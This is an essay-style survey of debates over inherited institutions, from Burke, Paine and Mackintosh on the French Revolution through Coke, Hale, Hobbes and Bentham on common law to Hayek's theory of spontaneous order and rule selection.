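Paine argued that anyone who looks to the past for authority must go back to the creation, when God made all men equal. He was answering Burke's appeal to old authority with an appeal to an older one, and his argument won't persuade anyone who doesn't share his theology.

A defender of prescription can avoid the argument, because a title based on long possession doesn't depend on what came before the possession. Someone defending inherited knowledge can reply that trial and error would leave contradictory precedents, since later practice corrects earlier practice. But this reply implies that the latest revision is the best one, and it gives no reason to think that revision should have stopped in 1688.

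In *Rights of Man Part the Second* (1792), Paine added that a precedent is often a warning rather than an example. He also set out a different way for a state to learn from experience. Pennsylvania's constitution, he wrote, provided for a review every seven years so that errors would not accumulate. The American states had agreed to a federal plan in 1781, found that it gave the central government too little power, and replaced it within a decade. Burke tended to contrast experience with design, but these cases suggest that people can design ways to learn from experience. The Americans also relied on inherited institutions, since they kept English common law, juries and elected assemblies throughout and had long practice in using them.

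### Could France have been repaired?

James Mackintosh, a twenty-five-year-old Scot turning from medicine to law, accepted more of Burke's outlook than Paine did. In *Vindiciae Gallicae* (1791), he argued that France could not avoid a revolution. He thought Britain needed reform but could still avoid revolution.

Mackintosh concluded that French society was too diseased for partial remedies, and that the National Assembly was right to abolish the nobles' and clergy's privileges and create new institutions. According to his editor Donald Winch's summary of the argument, England had developed a class of merchants and professional men who could sustain representative institutions, but in France the feudal nobility had declined before any other class was ready to take its place, leaving the country with a despotism. By the late 1780s the French monarchy was also close to bankruptcy.

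Mackintosh argues, in effect, that a society can gradually correct its institutions only if someone within them has both the power and the wish to do so. France's recent history gives him some support, because ministers had repeatedly proposed tax reforms and privileged bodies had blocked them. But it is hard to show that no gradual reform could have worked, and Mackintosh was writing after the attempt had been abandoned.

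Burke had suggested that the French should rebuild their old constitution, like a castle whose walls and foundations still stood. Wollstonecraft asked why they should rebuild walls "whose foundations could scarcely be explored". Her argument is better because the Estates-General, the old assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners, had not met between 1614 and 1789. Nobody alive had ever sat in one or seen how it settled a dispute, so whatever practical knowledge its members once had could not have been passed down.

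### Burke's *Appeal*

Burke answered in August 1791 with *An Appeal from the New to the Old Whigs*. He quoted Paine at length without naming him and declined to refute him, suggesting that the criminal courts might do it. Much of the pamphlet is history, in which Burke quoted the Whig politicians who prosecuted a clergyman named Henry Sacheverell in 1710 for preaching against the principles of 1688. They had defended the Revolution as an act of necessity, not as the use of a general right to choose kings. The quotations are a fair reply to Price about what the old Whigs believed, but they don't show that the old Whigs were correct.

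Burke then argued that many duties do not come from consent. Children owe their parents something even though they never chose them, and he thought that people are born with obligations to their country in the same way. Wollstonecraft had already answered this by arguing that a father who tries to sell his child as a slave has no claim to obedience. Her example shows that even if people are born with duties, it remains an open question what those duties are.

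Burke's best argument concerns majorities. He wrote that a crowd of individuals becomes a people only through shared conventions, including the rule that a majority binds everyone else. If every inherited arrangement lapses, this rule lapses too, and nobody can say whose votes count or within what borders. This is a serious objection to Jefferson's calculation, which assumed majority rule. It shows that people must keep some inherited rules while they change others, but not which ones, so a reformer who wanted to widen the vote could easily accept it.

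Burke repeated that the constitution was the work of many minds over many ages. He compared the reformers to a man who knows better than to meddle with his clock but thinks he can take a state apart. The comparison supports caution more than it supports praise for the constitution, because someone who doesn't understand a clock can judge it only by whether it keeps time. In the *Appeal*, Burke did not answer Wollstonecraft's point about the planters.

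### The Terror as evidence

In September 1792 crowds in Paris massacred prisoners, and in January 1793 the revolutionary government executed Louis XVI. During the Terror of 1793–94 its courts had roughly 17,000 people executed. Paine, who had taken a seat in the French legislature, spent most of 1794 in a Paris prison. Mackintosh apologised to Burke, and by 1799 was telling law students that time is wiser than human invention.

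Burke deserves credit for warning in 1790, when France was fairly calm, that the Revolution would turn violent and end in the rule of a general. The Terror is good evidence that removing most of a country's institutions at once is dangerous, but it is not much evidence that those institutions were wise, because a country can depend on bad institutions to keep order.

Mackintosh had blamed the early violence on foreign threats and internal enemies, and by 1793 France was fighting both a European war and a civil war. Governments in that position often kill people whatever their theory of politics. The wars only partly excuse the revolutionaries, who had themselves declared war on Austria and had helped start the civil war by their treatment of the Church.

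The Terror also does not refute the claim that the living may change their government, because people can use a right badly. It is harder to reconcile with Paine's prediction that a free public "will not decide wrong, unless it decides too hastily". Burke had made a similar exception for haste when he said that the species almost always acts rightly if it has time. These exceptions make both claims hard to disprove by pointing to events.

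Burke's warning that political causes often take effect late must also apply to the Revolution. When the Bourbon kings returned in 1814, they let the buyers of confiscated Church land keep it. Within a few decades, those buyers had the kind of title that Burke defended.

One successful prediction should also carry limited weight, because many writers were forecasting the future of France and people remember the one who was right. In 1815 Mackintosh, by then older and far more cautious, declared a second Bourbon restoration impossible a few months before it happened.

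## How could judge-made law hold more reason than any judge?

Burke's best example of knowledge that builds up over generations was the law of the English courts, which he called "the collected reason of ages" while admitting its "defects, redundancies, and errors". Most customs leave no trace of how they arose, but courts keep records of who sued whom and what the judges decided, often with their reasons. The law is therefore a good place to look for the process Burke had in mind.

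### How precedent works

Much of English law came from judges' decisions rather than from Parliament. Suppose that no statute mentions sparks from railway engines, and a spark burns a farmer's wheat. The farmer sues, and the judges have to decide the case. If they make the railway pay because it could have fitted a guard to the chimney, their decision becomes a precedent, and later courts should decide similar cases the same way. The next farmer to sue has stacked straw right against the track. The railway's lawyer argues that this case is different, and the judges agree. They have "distinguished" the precedent, meaning they left it standing but limited it to farmers who took reasonable care. After a hundred such cases, there is a detailed rule about sparks that nobody set out to write.

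Lawyers call judge-made law common law. In *Of Reports of Judicial Decisions*, a lecture from the 1820s, the American judge James Kent described it as natural justice and "cultivated reason" applied to particular cases. Courts today must normally follow the courts above them, and a high court can overrule its own precedents but seldom does. Seventeenth-century judges had more freedom and treated an earlier decision as strong evidence of what the law was.

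### Coke and the king

On 10 November 1607 Sir Edward Coke, chief justice of one of the main royal courts, argued with James I about who could decide cases. The common-law judges had been issuing prohibitions, orders that stopped the church courts from hearing cases the judges thought were outside church jurisdiction. The Archbishop of Canterbury complained and advised the king that judges were only his delegates, so he could take any case from them and decide it himself.

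In *Prohibitions del Roy*, Coke reports that he denied, with the support of all the other judges, that King James could decide cases himself. James answered that the law was founded on reason, and that he had reason as well as the judges. Coke granted that God had given the king great natural gifts, but said that cases about people's lives and property called for "the artificiall reason and judgment of Law", which takes long study and experience. By "artificial" he meant acquired by skill. James took offence and said it was treason to put the king under the law. Coke replied with a line from the medieval judge Henry de Bracton, that the king is under no man, but under God and the law.

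This account was first published in 1656, long after both men had died. Berman (1994), in *Origins of Historical Jurisprudence*, calls it highly coloured but notes that other sources confirm many parts of it.

Coke also argued that a subject whom the king wronged by a bad judgment would have no remedy, because nobody could sue the king. That would be a good reason to keep James off the bench even if he had been the best lawyer in England.

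Artificial reason, as Coke described it to King James, is a skill that the king himself could in principle have learned. Coke made a bolder claim the following year in Calvin's Case, in a passage that Pocock quotes. He wrote that wise men had "fined and refined" the law over many ages, and that no one could have produced it in a single age, even with "the wisdom of all the men in the world" in his head. On this view, even the pooled knowledge of a whole generation could not match the law, because the law has also been tested in practice for centuries.

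Coke's own career raises a doubt about how much guidance the precedents gave. As a judge he had held that a prisoner whom the king's council had jailed had no right to bail. Later, as a member of Parliament, he saw fellow members going to prison, returned to his books and found precedents for the opposite view. He said his old guide had deceived him, and added, "I have now better guides". His second opinion was probably the better one. But fresh experience sent him looking, and when a good lawyer can find precedents for either side, much of the reasoning is left to the lawyer.

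### Hobbes's two months and Hale's reply

Thomas Hobbes, who thought that only an undivided sovereign power could keep the peace, attacked Coke in *A Dialogue between a Philosopher and a Student of the Common Laws*, written in the 1660s and published after Hobbes's death. The philosopher objects that if nothing unreasonable can be law, anyone may call a law unreasonable and disobey it. The lawyer replies that Coke meant artificial reason. The philosopher answers that there is no reason on earth but human reason, and that lawyers learn their subject as mathematicians do, by studying it with ordinary reason. "It is not wisdom, but authority that makes a law," he says, and Coke was a judge only because the king made him one. He thinks he could prepare himself for a judge's work in a month or two.

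Hobbes was right that wisdom does not make a rule binding, since even a wise legal treatise has no force until someone with authority adopts it. But a rule could get its force from the king and its content from centuries of judges. Hobbes argued against this by pointing out that kings and parliaments had made England's laws, and that not one in twenty of the people they consulted was a learned lawyer. That may be true of statutes, but the lawyer in Hobbes's dialogue objects that Coke was talking about the common law. The philosopher in the dialogue holds that common law is simply natural reason, which everyone has. A judge may well be able to work out by natural reason that careless people should pay for the damage they do, but not how far from a railway a careful farmer stacks straw.

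Sir Matthew Hale, one of the leading judges of the age, read Hobbes's manuscript and drafted a reply that was not printed until the twentieth century. He argued that people reason well only about things they have practised. His example, which Berman quotes, was Cicero, an excellent orator but "an ordinary statesman and a worse poet". Hale considered law the hardest subject of all, because hardly any two human actions are alike in every circumstance that matters. He thought moral philosophers usually made the worst judges, because their subtle theories led them away from ordinary ideas of right and wrong.

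Hale's most important argument is that a law's consequences are hard to foresee. He wrote that it is very difficult to make a law that cures one evil without causing another equally bad, as a medicine for one disease may kill a patient who also has a second. Long experience reveals advantages and drawbacks that even the wisest council would be unable "att first to foresee", in words Pocock quotes. If a law has lasted, people may therefore presume that it has worked in the situations that have arisen so far, even if nobody remembers why it was made. Hale preferred a law under which a kingdom had been happily governed for four or five hundred years to a new theory of his own, even though he understood the theory better.

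This is a good argument. A legislator who made railways pay for every fire might not think of the farmer who stacks straw by the track and waits for compensation, whereas judges would learn about him from the next case. But they learn only about harms that someone brings to court. For centuries a married woman could not normally sue without her husband, so judges heard little about what marriage law did to wives.

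Hale's example of inherited land is less convincing. Until Parliament abolished the rule in 1925, English land passed to the eldest son unless a local custom provided otherwise. Hale pointed out that even the cleverest person could not discover this rule by reading Plato or Aristotle. The same is true of the rule about which side of the road the English drive on. His example shows that some rules are conventions people have to look up, but not that those conventions are wise.

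Hale thought that the law changed over time. He compared it to the Argonauts' ship in Greek legend, which came home the same ship although its crew had replaced nearly all its timbers on the way. His outlook is close to Burke's, but Pocock sees no reason to think that Burke knew Hale's reply to Hobbes. Burke did know Hale's history of the common law, and in his youth considered it unworthy of its author. Their views are probably similar because both men drew on assumptions that English lawyers had shared for generations.

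### Bentham's dog

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, trained as a barrister and came to despise judge-made law. In *Truth versus Ashhurst* (1792), he compared judges to a man who waits until his dog does something he dislikes and then beats it. Similarly, the first railway to lose a case about sparks had no rule to consult beforehand. The judges would say they were only declaring what the law had always been, but Bentham thought this was a fiction that let them make law and apply it retroactively.

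He also complained that ordinary people could not find out what the law was. Kent, who admired the common law, gives figures that support the complaint. Not counting statutes, a well-stocked English law library in 1826 held 648 volumes, 364 of them reported cases. Kent told students not to try to read them all, and regretted that practising lawyers had to rely so much on summaries.

Bentham's third complaint was that the profession had an interest in keeping things this way. Lawyers, and many judges and court officials, lived on fees, so they earned more when cases were slow and complicated. He called them "Judge and Co.", as if they were a trading firm. This objection weakens Coke's claim the most. Punishing people under rules they could not have known is unfair, but the rules might still be good. If the "grave and learned men" who refined the law gained from making it complicated, some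 of the refinement served their incomes.

Bentham wanted a complete written code to replace the common law. *Postema and the Common Law Tradition* (Lobban, 2022) re-examines the philosopher Gerald Postema's controversial reading that Bentham hoped to combine a code's certainty with flexibility for judges in particular cases. If Postema is right, Bentham had seen the problem that worried Hale. Kent used Hale's words against the "bold projectors" who expected to draft a perfect code at one attempt, even though the law of a great kingdom has to deal with endless particulars. But a code can draw on existing law. The drafters of the French Civil Code of 1804 took much of it from Roman law and old French custom, and so kept much of what earlier courts had learned, in a form that people could read before they acted.

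### Counting judges as votes

If the law really pools the judgment of many judges, Condorcet's jury theorem gives a way to calculate how much it gains. For an odd number *n* of independent judges, each with the same chance *p* of being right, the chance that the majority is right is the sum, over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 up to *n*, of

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of *n*.

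If each judge is right 55 percent of the time, a majority of three is right about 57 percent of the time, a majority of 11 about 63 percent, and a majority of 101 about 84 percent. The law would then hold much more reason than any of the judges who made it. By the same theorem, when each judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority less reliable. If a prejudice common to the profession lowers each judge to 45 percent, the majority of 101 will be right only about 16 percent of the time.

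Judges who follow precedent do not decide independently. If ten of the hundred later judges copy the first judge and the other ninety think for themselves, the majority's chance of being right drops from 84 percent to about 73. If twenty copy, it drops to about 58. In that case the first judge controls 21 of the 101 votes. When that judge is right, a correct majority needs only 30 of the other 80 to be right, which is almost certain. When the first judge is wrong, it needs 51 of the 80, which happens only about 7 percent of the time. If all hundred copy, the law is as reliable as the first judge.

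Careful judges can end up in much the same place as those lazy copiers, as Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. Suppose each judge has one private piece of evidence, which is right 55 percent of the time, and can see how earlier judges ruled but not what evidence they had. The first two judges rule for the farmer. The third has evidence for the railway, but two pieces of evidence outweigh one, so the third judge sensibly rules for the farmer too. Every later judge is in the same position. If judges follow their own evidence whenever the two sides are evenly balanced, the line of cases settles on the right answer about 60 percent of the time, whether a hundred judges follow or ten thousand.

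### Sunstein, Vermeule and the ages

In *Burkean Minimalism*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) described a school of judges who apply Burke's outlook. They decide one case at a time on narrow grounds and build on long-standing practice because they trust it more than their own theories. Sunstein has some sympathy with them, since small steps limit the damage when a judge is wrong. One reason to trust a long-standing practice is that many people have contributed to it, but he recognises that this argument fails if most of them were following the crowd. A practice may also have developed without contributions from the people it hurts. In 1896 the US Supreme Court upheld segregated railway carriages partly by appealing to the people's established customs and traditions.

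Vermeule's Burkean paradox, that people who defer to a tradition add nothing to its wisdom, applies especially to courts, where deferring is part of the job. Another of his objections to counting dead judges as votes is that they knew less. Bentham had joked that what people call old times were the world's youth, so the wisdom of our ancestors is the wisdom of the cradle. If judges in earlier centuries were right 51 percent of the time instead of 55, a majority of 101 of them would be right only about 58 percent of the time, and a single modern judge who was right 60 percent of the time would do better.

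The other objection is that earlier judges and lawmakers were answering different questions. Coke and his colleagues, for example, relied on statutes of the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries to restrict England's church courts. Berman points out that Parliament had aimed those statutes at courts answering to the pope. By 1607 the church courts answered to the king. Coke may have used the old laws well, but the people who passed them had never considered the question he was deciding.

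Vermeule adds that anyone who trusts judge-made law because many judges contributed to it should consider legislatures too. A modern parliament has hundreds of members, whose working lives are usually more varied than those of judges. Courts therefore have no automatic advantage in numbers, though a parliament's decisions can still be wrong, since its members follow party leaders much as judges follow precedent.

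Unlike the judges in the cascade, courts publish their reasons. With the same numbers as before, a judge who could read the evidence behind a hundred earlier rulings and weigh it all afresh would be right about 84 percent of the time, however much the earlier judges had copied one another's conclusions. This works only if the reasons survive and somebody reads them. The lawyers who relied on summaries were getting mostly the conclusions. Hale was proudest of old laws whose reasons nobody could recover, but those are the laws where a modern judge has the least chance of checking whether anyone was thinking independently.

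Hale himself went badly wrong with this reasoning in 1662, when he tried two women from Lowestoft, Amy Denny and Rose Cullender, for witchcraft. He told the jury that witches certainly existed, because Scripture affirmed it and all nations had wisely made laws against them. The jury convicted, and both women hanged. Hale treated each nation's laws as separate evidence, but the lawmakers of Christian Europe had read the same Bible verses and many of the same learned books, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than their number suggested.

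### Rules that people keep fighting

In 1977, Paul Rubin's *Why Is the Common Law Efficient?* and George Priest's *The Common Law Process and the Selection of Efficient Rules* proposed that the law could improve without wise judges, because people choose which rules to fight over in court. Rubin and Priest were trying to explain the legal scholar Richard Posner's claim that common-law rules tend to be efficient, which roughly means that they keep the total cost of accidents and precautions as low as possible.

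Suppose a chimney guard would cost a railway £40 a year and save the farmers along the line £100 a year in burnt crops. A rule that does not make the railway pay for the damage is inefficient, because it wastes £60 a year. In Rubin's account, the farmers have more reason to keep suing than the railway has to keep resisting, because the rule costs them £100 a year and changing it would cost the railway only £40. Once the rule changes, the railway would gain only £40 a year by getting the old one back, so it fits the guard and the lawsuits die down. Priest argued that the process does not require either side to plan for future cases. An inefficient rule causes larger losses, and people are less likely to settle out of court when more money is at stake.

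The effect can be large even if the judges know nothing. If people challenge an inefficient rule every five years on average and an efficient one every twenty, and judges decide by tossing a coin, an inefficient rule lasts an average of ten years and an efficient one forty. The law is then efficient four-fifths of the time. If the judges prefer the inefficient rule and choose it three times out of four, the law is still efficient about 57 percent of the time. However, Robert Cooter and Lewis Kornhauser (1980) proved more generally in *Can Litigation Improve the Law Without the Help of Judges?* that the process, left to itself, never settles and keeps moving between better and worse rules.

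Precedent plays a different role here than in the jury theorem. Judges who follow precedent keep a rule in place between challenges, so people can find out what losses it causes them. But some judges must be willing to depart from the rule when it is challenged, because if every judge always followed precedent, bad rules would last as long as good ones.

Rubin saw that his version works well only if both sides expect to be back in court. A railway knows there will be more fires, but a farmer may have only one and will usually accept a payment. The railway can then settle the strong cases and fight the weak ones in court until the precedents favour it. A similar process may have helped preserve an English rule, from an 1837 case, that workers could not sue an employer for injuries caused by a fellow worker's carelessness. Employers could expect many such claims, and an injured worker only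 one. Parliament abolished the rule in 1948.

Efficiency also leaves out some things people want from the law, such as fairness. If the guard cost £140 instead of £40, the cheapest course would be to let the crops burn, but that would not settle whether the railway should compensate the farmers.

*The Evolution of Common Law* (2007), by the economists Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, models judges who want to bend the law towards their own preferences but must make some effort to distinguish a precedent. A judge who favours railways has to point to a new fact, such as where the straw was, and the rule takes account of that fact from then on. A later judge who favours farmers will add another. On average the biases partly cancel out and the law becomes more precise, although it reaches full efficiency only in special conditions. Their *Overruling and the Instability of Law*, from the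 same year, instead lets judges replace a precedent outright. The judges then need no new facts, and the rule swings back and forth with their opinions. If the models are roughly right, Hale was wise to prefer reworking old decisions to starting again.

In *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (2010), Anthony Niblett, Richard Posner and Shleifer tested the prediction that judge-made law steadily improves. They collected 461 decisions on building disputes made by American state appeal courts from 1970 to 2005. The rule they studied generally stops someone who has suffered only a financial loss from suing for negligence, and leaves them with whatever their contract provides. The owner of an office block with badly laid floors, for example, may have no claim against a subcontractor if the two had no contract. The courts did not converge on a stable version of the rule, and different states went in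 different directions. The parties' relative economic power also influenced the outcomes.

Evidence on one rule over thirty-five years cannot refute a theory about how law develops over centuries. But this was a commercial field in which many firms expect to be in court again, so Rubin's mechanism should have had a better chance of working there than in most fields.

Other evidence compares whole countries. Drawing on Hayek's admiration for the English common lawyers, Paul Mahoney found in *The Common Law and Economic Growth* (2001) that common-law countries grew faster between 1960 and 1992 than countries with codes in the French or German tradition. He attributed this to common-law courts' better protection of property and contracts, especially against the government. But most of these countries got their legal system from a colonial power, along with its language, schools and trading partners,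 so the effect of the courts is hard to isolate. Courts that protect people from the government could also make a country richer even if lawsuits didn't replace bad rules with better ones.

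## How does Hayek explain rules that nobody designed?

In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek (1982) called Burke a "great seer" but thought his work contained no systematic theory. Hayek tried to supply one that would cover manners, morals, language and trade as well as judge-made law, because courts deal with only a small part of what people do. He argued that people often take up a practice by accident, or for reasons unconnected with its benefits, and that it lasts because groups that follow it do better than others.

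Hayek contrasted this account with what he called constructivist rationalism, the view that an institution is sound only if somebody designed it or can justify it by explicit reasoning. He traced the view to the philosopher René Descartes, who resolved to accept nothing he could doubt. Descartes applied this test to beliefs, but his followers extended it to rules of conduct and rejected those they could not prove. Voltaire advised anyone who wanted good laws to burn the old ones and make new ones. The economist John Maynard Keynes recalled in 1938 that as young men he and his friends had claimed the right "to judge every individual case on its merits", regardless of custom.

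Hayek thought that people who reason well will notice how much they depend on processes they do not control, so he did not see his argument as an attack on reason. But few reformers are constructivists in his full sense. Someone can ask for a reason to keep one rule, such as the fishing village's spring closure, without proposing to rebuild society from nothing.

### Facts that nobody can collect

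Hayek's argument begins with how little each person knows. In a band of a few dozen hunters, everyone knows much the same things, because they all follow the same herd through the same weather. In a society of millions, each person knows a few things that hardly anyone else does, such as that a certain pump is about to fail or that a certain customer pays late. Other people's plans depend on these facts even though they don't know them. Hayek thought a city-dweller might well know less than a hunter and still live far better, because the city-dweller benefits from what strangers know.

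The market price was his favourite example of how this happens. In a 1945 essay he imagined that a source of tin had dried up, or that somebody had found a new use for tin. Either way, the price rises, and people all over the world use less tin without knowing which of the two has happened. Gerald Postema explains in *Nature as First Custom* that the price lets people adjust to the facts that moved it without containing those facts, which stay scattered.

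Hayek used the term "synoptic delusion" for the fiction that one mind could know all the relevant facts and work out a good society from them. He thought plans for whole societies look clear only because the planners have left out everything they do not know. He did not expect science to help much, because scientists discover general laws but also need the particular facts to predict a particular event. For instance, biologists understand how species evolve but cannot say which species will exist in a million years.

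Hayek concluded that neither science nor "any known technique" allows one mind to take account of everything that different people know. In a footnote he applied this to computers, which can process the facts people give them but do not help people discover those facts. Since his worry was about collecting facts, faster calculation would not resolve it, though better ways of collecting them might.

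If Hayek is right about this, nobody can plan a whole society in detail and get the results they intended. But it does not follow that inherited rules suit the facts people do not know. To show that, he needed an account of what rules are and where they come from.

### Rules that people cannot state

Hayek used "rule" to mean a tendency to act, or to refrain from acting, in a certain way, whether or not anyone has put it into words. He usually illustrated this with children's speech. He repeated a story from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson about a boy who said of his toy that "Father buyed it for him." The boy had probably never heard an adult say "buyed". He had picked up the pattern of the English past tense from other verbs and applied it to "buy", though he could not have explained what a past tense was.

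Hayek thought that people learn manners and morals in much the same way, by copying particular actions and extending them to new cases. He doubted that anyone had ever written down all the rules of fair play, yet most players can recognise a foul.

On Hayek's account, people obeyed rules long before they stated them, and began stating them mainly because of quarrels. Suppose that whoever finds a stranded whale has always taken the first cut. Then two people reach a whale together and ask the chief to decide. Nobody has met this case before, so whatever the chief announces will go further than the old practice did. Yet everyone, including the chief, may believe he has only said what the custom always was. Bentham had dismissed such claims by English judges as fiction, but Hayek's account suggests that a judge could make one sincerely and still be creating a new rule.

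Postema objects that a tendency to behave in a certain way is not yet a rule. Glass tends to shatter when hit, but a pane that survives the blow has not broken a rule the way a cheating player has. People follow a rule, in the sense that matters for custom, only if they understand that they could break it and that others would count this as wrong. Hayek seldom stressed this, but his theory depends on it, because in his account people who knowingly break old rules introduce many of the new ones.

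### From rules to an order

Hayek distinguished the rules people follow from the overall pattern that results when many people follow them. He called the pattern a spontaneous order if nobody had arranged it. His simplest example is a school experiment in which iron filings on a sheet of paper form curved chains above a magnet. Anyone who knows some physics can predict the general shape of the curves, but nobody can predict where a given filing will end up, because that depends on its weight, its starting position and every roughness in the paper. Similarly, someone who knows the rules of property and contract can predict that bakers will mostly find flour to buy, but not which mill each will buy from.

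Some rules produce no order at all. If everyone attacked or fled from every person they met, their behaviour would be perfectly regular, but they could never cooperate. Postema notes that, on Hayek's view, the same set of rules can lead to different orders in different circumstances, and different sets of rules can lead to the same order. Hayek accepted that a spontaneous order is not necessarily a good one.

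Hayek also accepted that a spontaneous order could rest entirely on rules that people had designed. For example, a parliament can write a highway code without deciding who will drive where. His preference for spontaneous order is therefore not, by itself, a reason to prefer old rules to new ones.

Hayek argued that a rule's effects depend on the other rules around it. A custom that lets farmers fence their land may do good where another custom lets neighbours cross it to reach the well, and great harm where there is no such custom. Nobody can judge the fencing custom on its own. He therefore thought people could criticise any single rule by how well it fits with the others, but could not sensibly replace all the rules at once.

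### How a new rule takes hold

Hayek never set out his theory of selection in one place, and Postema reconstructs it by comparing it with biology. An animal's genes shape its traits, and its traits affect whether it leaves offspring. In Hayek's theory, a group's rules correspond to the genes, and the order those rules produce corresponds to the traits. Groups compete, and each group's rules survive or disappear with the order they support.

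New rules start with individuals who break old ones, either by mistake or because they hope to gain. They do not need to understand what would happen if everyone did the same. Hayek wrote that the law-breakers who became "path-breakers" were pursuing their own advantage, and that some of their practices turned out to benefit their groups. Other people see that a practice works and copy it. If enough people do, the group's order changes, and the group gains or loses ground against its neighbours. A successful group may conquer the others or raise more children. Hayek thought attracting outsiders was perhaps more important than having more children.

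Hayek distinguished this theory from Social Darwinism, whose supporters had applied natural selection to the inborn qualities of individuals. In his theory, practices and institutions compete, and people can learn or drop them within a lifetime, so change can be much faster than in biological evolution. He also denied that societies must pass through fixed stages. The outcome depends on too many particular facts for anyone to predict it.

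A new practice therefore has to look successful to the individuals who might copy it, and it has to help the group, or at least not ruin it. These two requirements can easily conflict. A trader who waters down his milk profits, and his neighbours may copy him long before the town's reputation suffers.

Postema finds further gaps in Hayek's account of copying. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume described a "sensible knave" who profits from other people's honesty and has no wish to change the rules. Someone who sees a person break a custom has to decide whether that person is a knave or is following a new rule. Postema thinks Hayek can partly answer this problem, because Hayek believed that people want their own and others' conduct to make sense as rule-following, and do not simply seize every advantage.

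Even then, the onlooker has to work out which rule it is. If a fisherman sells his catch to a passing ship, neighbours who expected a share could equally conclude that people may keep what they catch, that fish should go to whoever pays most, or that guests come first. There are also rules that no one can try out alone. One driver, for example, cannot find out whether it is better for everyone to keep left. Postema concludes that imitation cannot explain everything Hayek used it to explain. People must be able to see that they share a problem and look for a rule that all of them could follow. Hayek was reluctant to credit them with that much understanding, because it would give reasoning a larger part in making customs than he wanted to admit.

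### Keeping the pots for a stranger

Hayek's main example is the change from sharing within a small band to property and trade with strangers. He estimated that human beings had spent some 50,000 generations in bands of fifteen to forty people, who followed a headman, shared what they had roughly according to need and defended their territory against everyone else. People had lived in larger settled societies for perhaps 500 generations, and most of them for only about 100. He believed that people had inherited feelings suited to the band, and that barter with outsiders, private ownership of land, binding contracts and lending at interest had all begun as breaches of custom.

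Suppose an inland village makes pots and needs salt. By custom, anyone with pots to spare gives them to whoever is short. One spring a potter promises forty pots to a trader from the coast, who will bring salt in the autumn. By autumn, several of her neighbours have broken their pots. If she followed the custom, she would give hers away, and the trader would find none and not come back. Instead she keeps them for the trader and gets her salt.

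Other potters notice the salt and start making their own bargains. Traders learn that people in this village keep their word, so more of them come. The villagers can preserve meat for the winter, and fewer go hungry. Families from poorer villages move in or adopt the same practices at home. All of this can happen without anyone foreseeing it, including the first potter, who only wanted salt.

The example also shows why Hayek thought rules had to be judged together. The potter can keep her promise only if the pots are hers to keep, and owning forty pots does her little good unless strangers keep their side of a bargain.

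The advantage need not be large. If the trading village grows by 1 percent a year, and a sharing village that began at the same size grows by half a percent, the trading village will have about 2.7 times as many people after two hundred years.

But the neighbour who has no pot can see forty of them in the potter's shed. Hayek acknowledged that the morals of the market meant "withholding from the known needy neighbours" things they might need, in order to serve thousands of strangers. He thought the band's feelings had never gone away, and he explained the modern demand for a just distribution of wealth as their return. Burke had valued inherited feelings because they make people keep a rule without stopping to think, whereas Hayek's traders have to keep their rules in spite of some of their strongest feelings.

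Hayek developed this part of the theory in his last book, *The Fatal Conceit* (1988). The title of its first chapter, "Between Instinct and Reason", describes where he placed the rules of trade and of "several property", meaning property that separate people own. He thought people had neither inherited these rules biologically nor worked them out. Hayek was eighty-nine when the book appeared, and the philosopher W. W. Bartley III had edited the text. *Hayek and the Forces of History*, a review of the book, holds that the central ideas were already in Hayek's manuscripts, and the 1979 epilogue to *Law, Legislation and Liberty* contains most of them.

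Hayek's account explains how a useful rule could feel wrong. But harmful rules feel wrong too, so resenting a rule does not show whether it is useful or harmful. Also, not everyone who objects to the potter's conduct does so from instinct. A neighbour might reason that the village could honour its bargains and still set aside a few pots for people who have none. Hayek himself accepted that a rich society could guarantee everyone a minimum income outside the market.

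Hayek acknowledged that people know almost nothing about how the rules of early groups developed, so he had to offer a "conjectural history" of the kind the eighteenth-century Scots had written. Such a history shows how property and trade could have spread without a designer, but evidence is needed to establish whether they spread through competition between groups.

### A filter instead of a store

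Burke wrote as if old opinions contained wisdom that a thoughtful person could find. Hayek sometimes used similar language. He described rules as the product of "the experience of generations", and thought that early people's rules probably contained more intelligence than their thoughts about their surroundings.

Postema argues that, strictly speaking, the rules in Hayek's theory contain no accumulated wisdom. On this reading, we can say only that groups have followed the rules in a wide range of circumstances and have done well enough to last. This fits Hayek's mechanism better than some of his own phrases, such as "experience", which suggests that somebody learned something. A group that dies out because of a bad rule learns nothing, and the groups that outlive it may never know why it failed.

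A custom that has passed through Hayek's filter can contain knowledge even if no villager ever had the facts in mind. Similarly, the grains that fall through a sieve are all small, though nobody measured them, and a person who examined them could work out roughly how big the holes were.

The difference affects what an inquirer should look for. If Burke is right about the spring fishing closure, it probably has a good reason that thoughtful villagers could recover by reflecting on it. If Hayek is right, perhaps nobody ever had a good reason for it, and an inquirer would do better to ask how the closure affects the fish and what happened to villages that never had a closure.

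Selection can also work only on rules that groups have tried. Postema points out that competition tests a group's rules against those of whichever neighbours it happened to have, in whatever conditions it happened to meet. If no village on the coast ever tried closing its fishery for two weeks instead of two months, the survival of the longer closure is no evidence of which is better. A group may also have dropped a better rule earlier and be unable to return to it.

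### What Hayek meant by success

Hayek variously described the winning groups as surviving, growing, prospering, prevailing over other groups or displacing them. Postema complains that Hayek never specified the criterion for winning, but suggests how he connected these ideas. On this reading, a group whose members can rely on one another achieves more of what they want. It therefore becomes richer and stronger, and outsiders join it, copy it or lose to it.

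A group sometimes does better by limiting its population than by growing. In a note, Hayek quotes the sociologist Alexander Carr-Saunders, who argued in 1922 that few customs could help a group more than those that kept its population down to a desirable size, among them abortion and infanticide. This is plausible for a band with a fixed territory. But when Hayek wrote about trading societies, he measured success largely by how many people they could support, and *The Fatal Conceit* has a chapter on population growth.

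Hayek wrote that the rules people had learned to obey had allowed the human race to increase immensely, but that he was less certain they had increased the pleasure of the individuals in it. He also denied that a group's success alone shows what people ought to do. It supports a conclusion about what they ought to do only for someone who wants the group to continue, and even then, he added, the group may not need every rule it now has.

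## Does competition between groups really shape norms?

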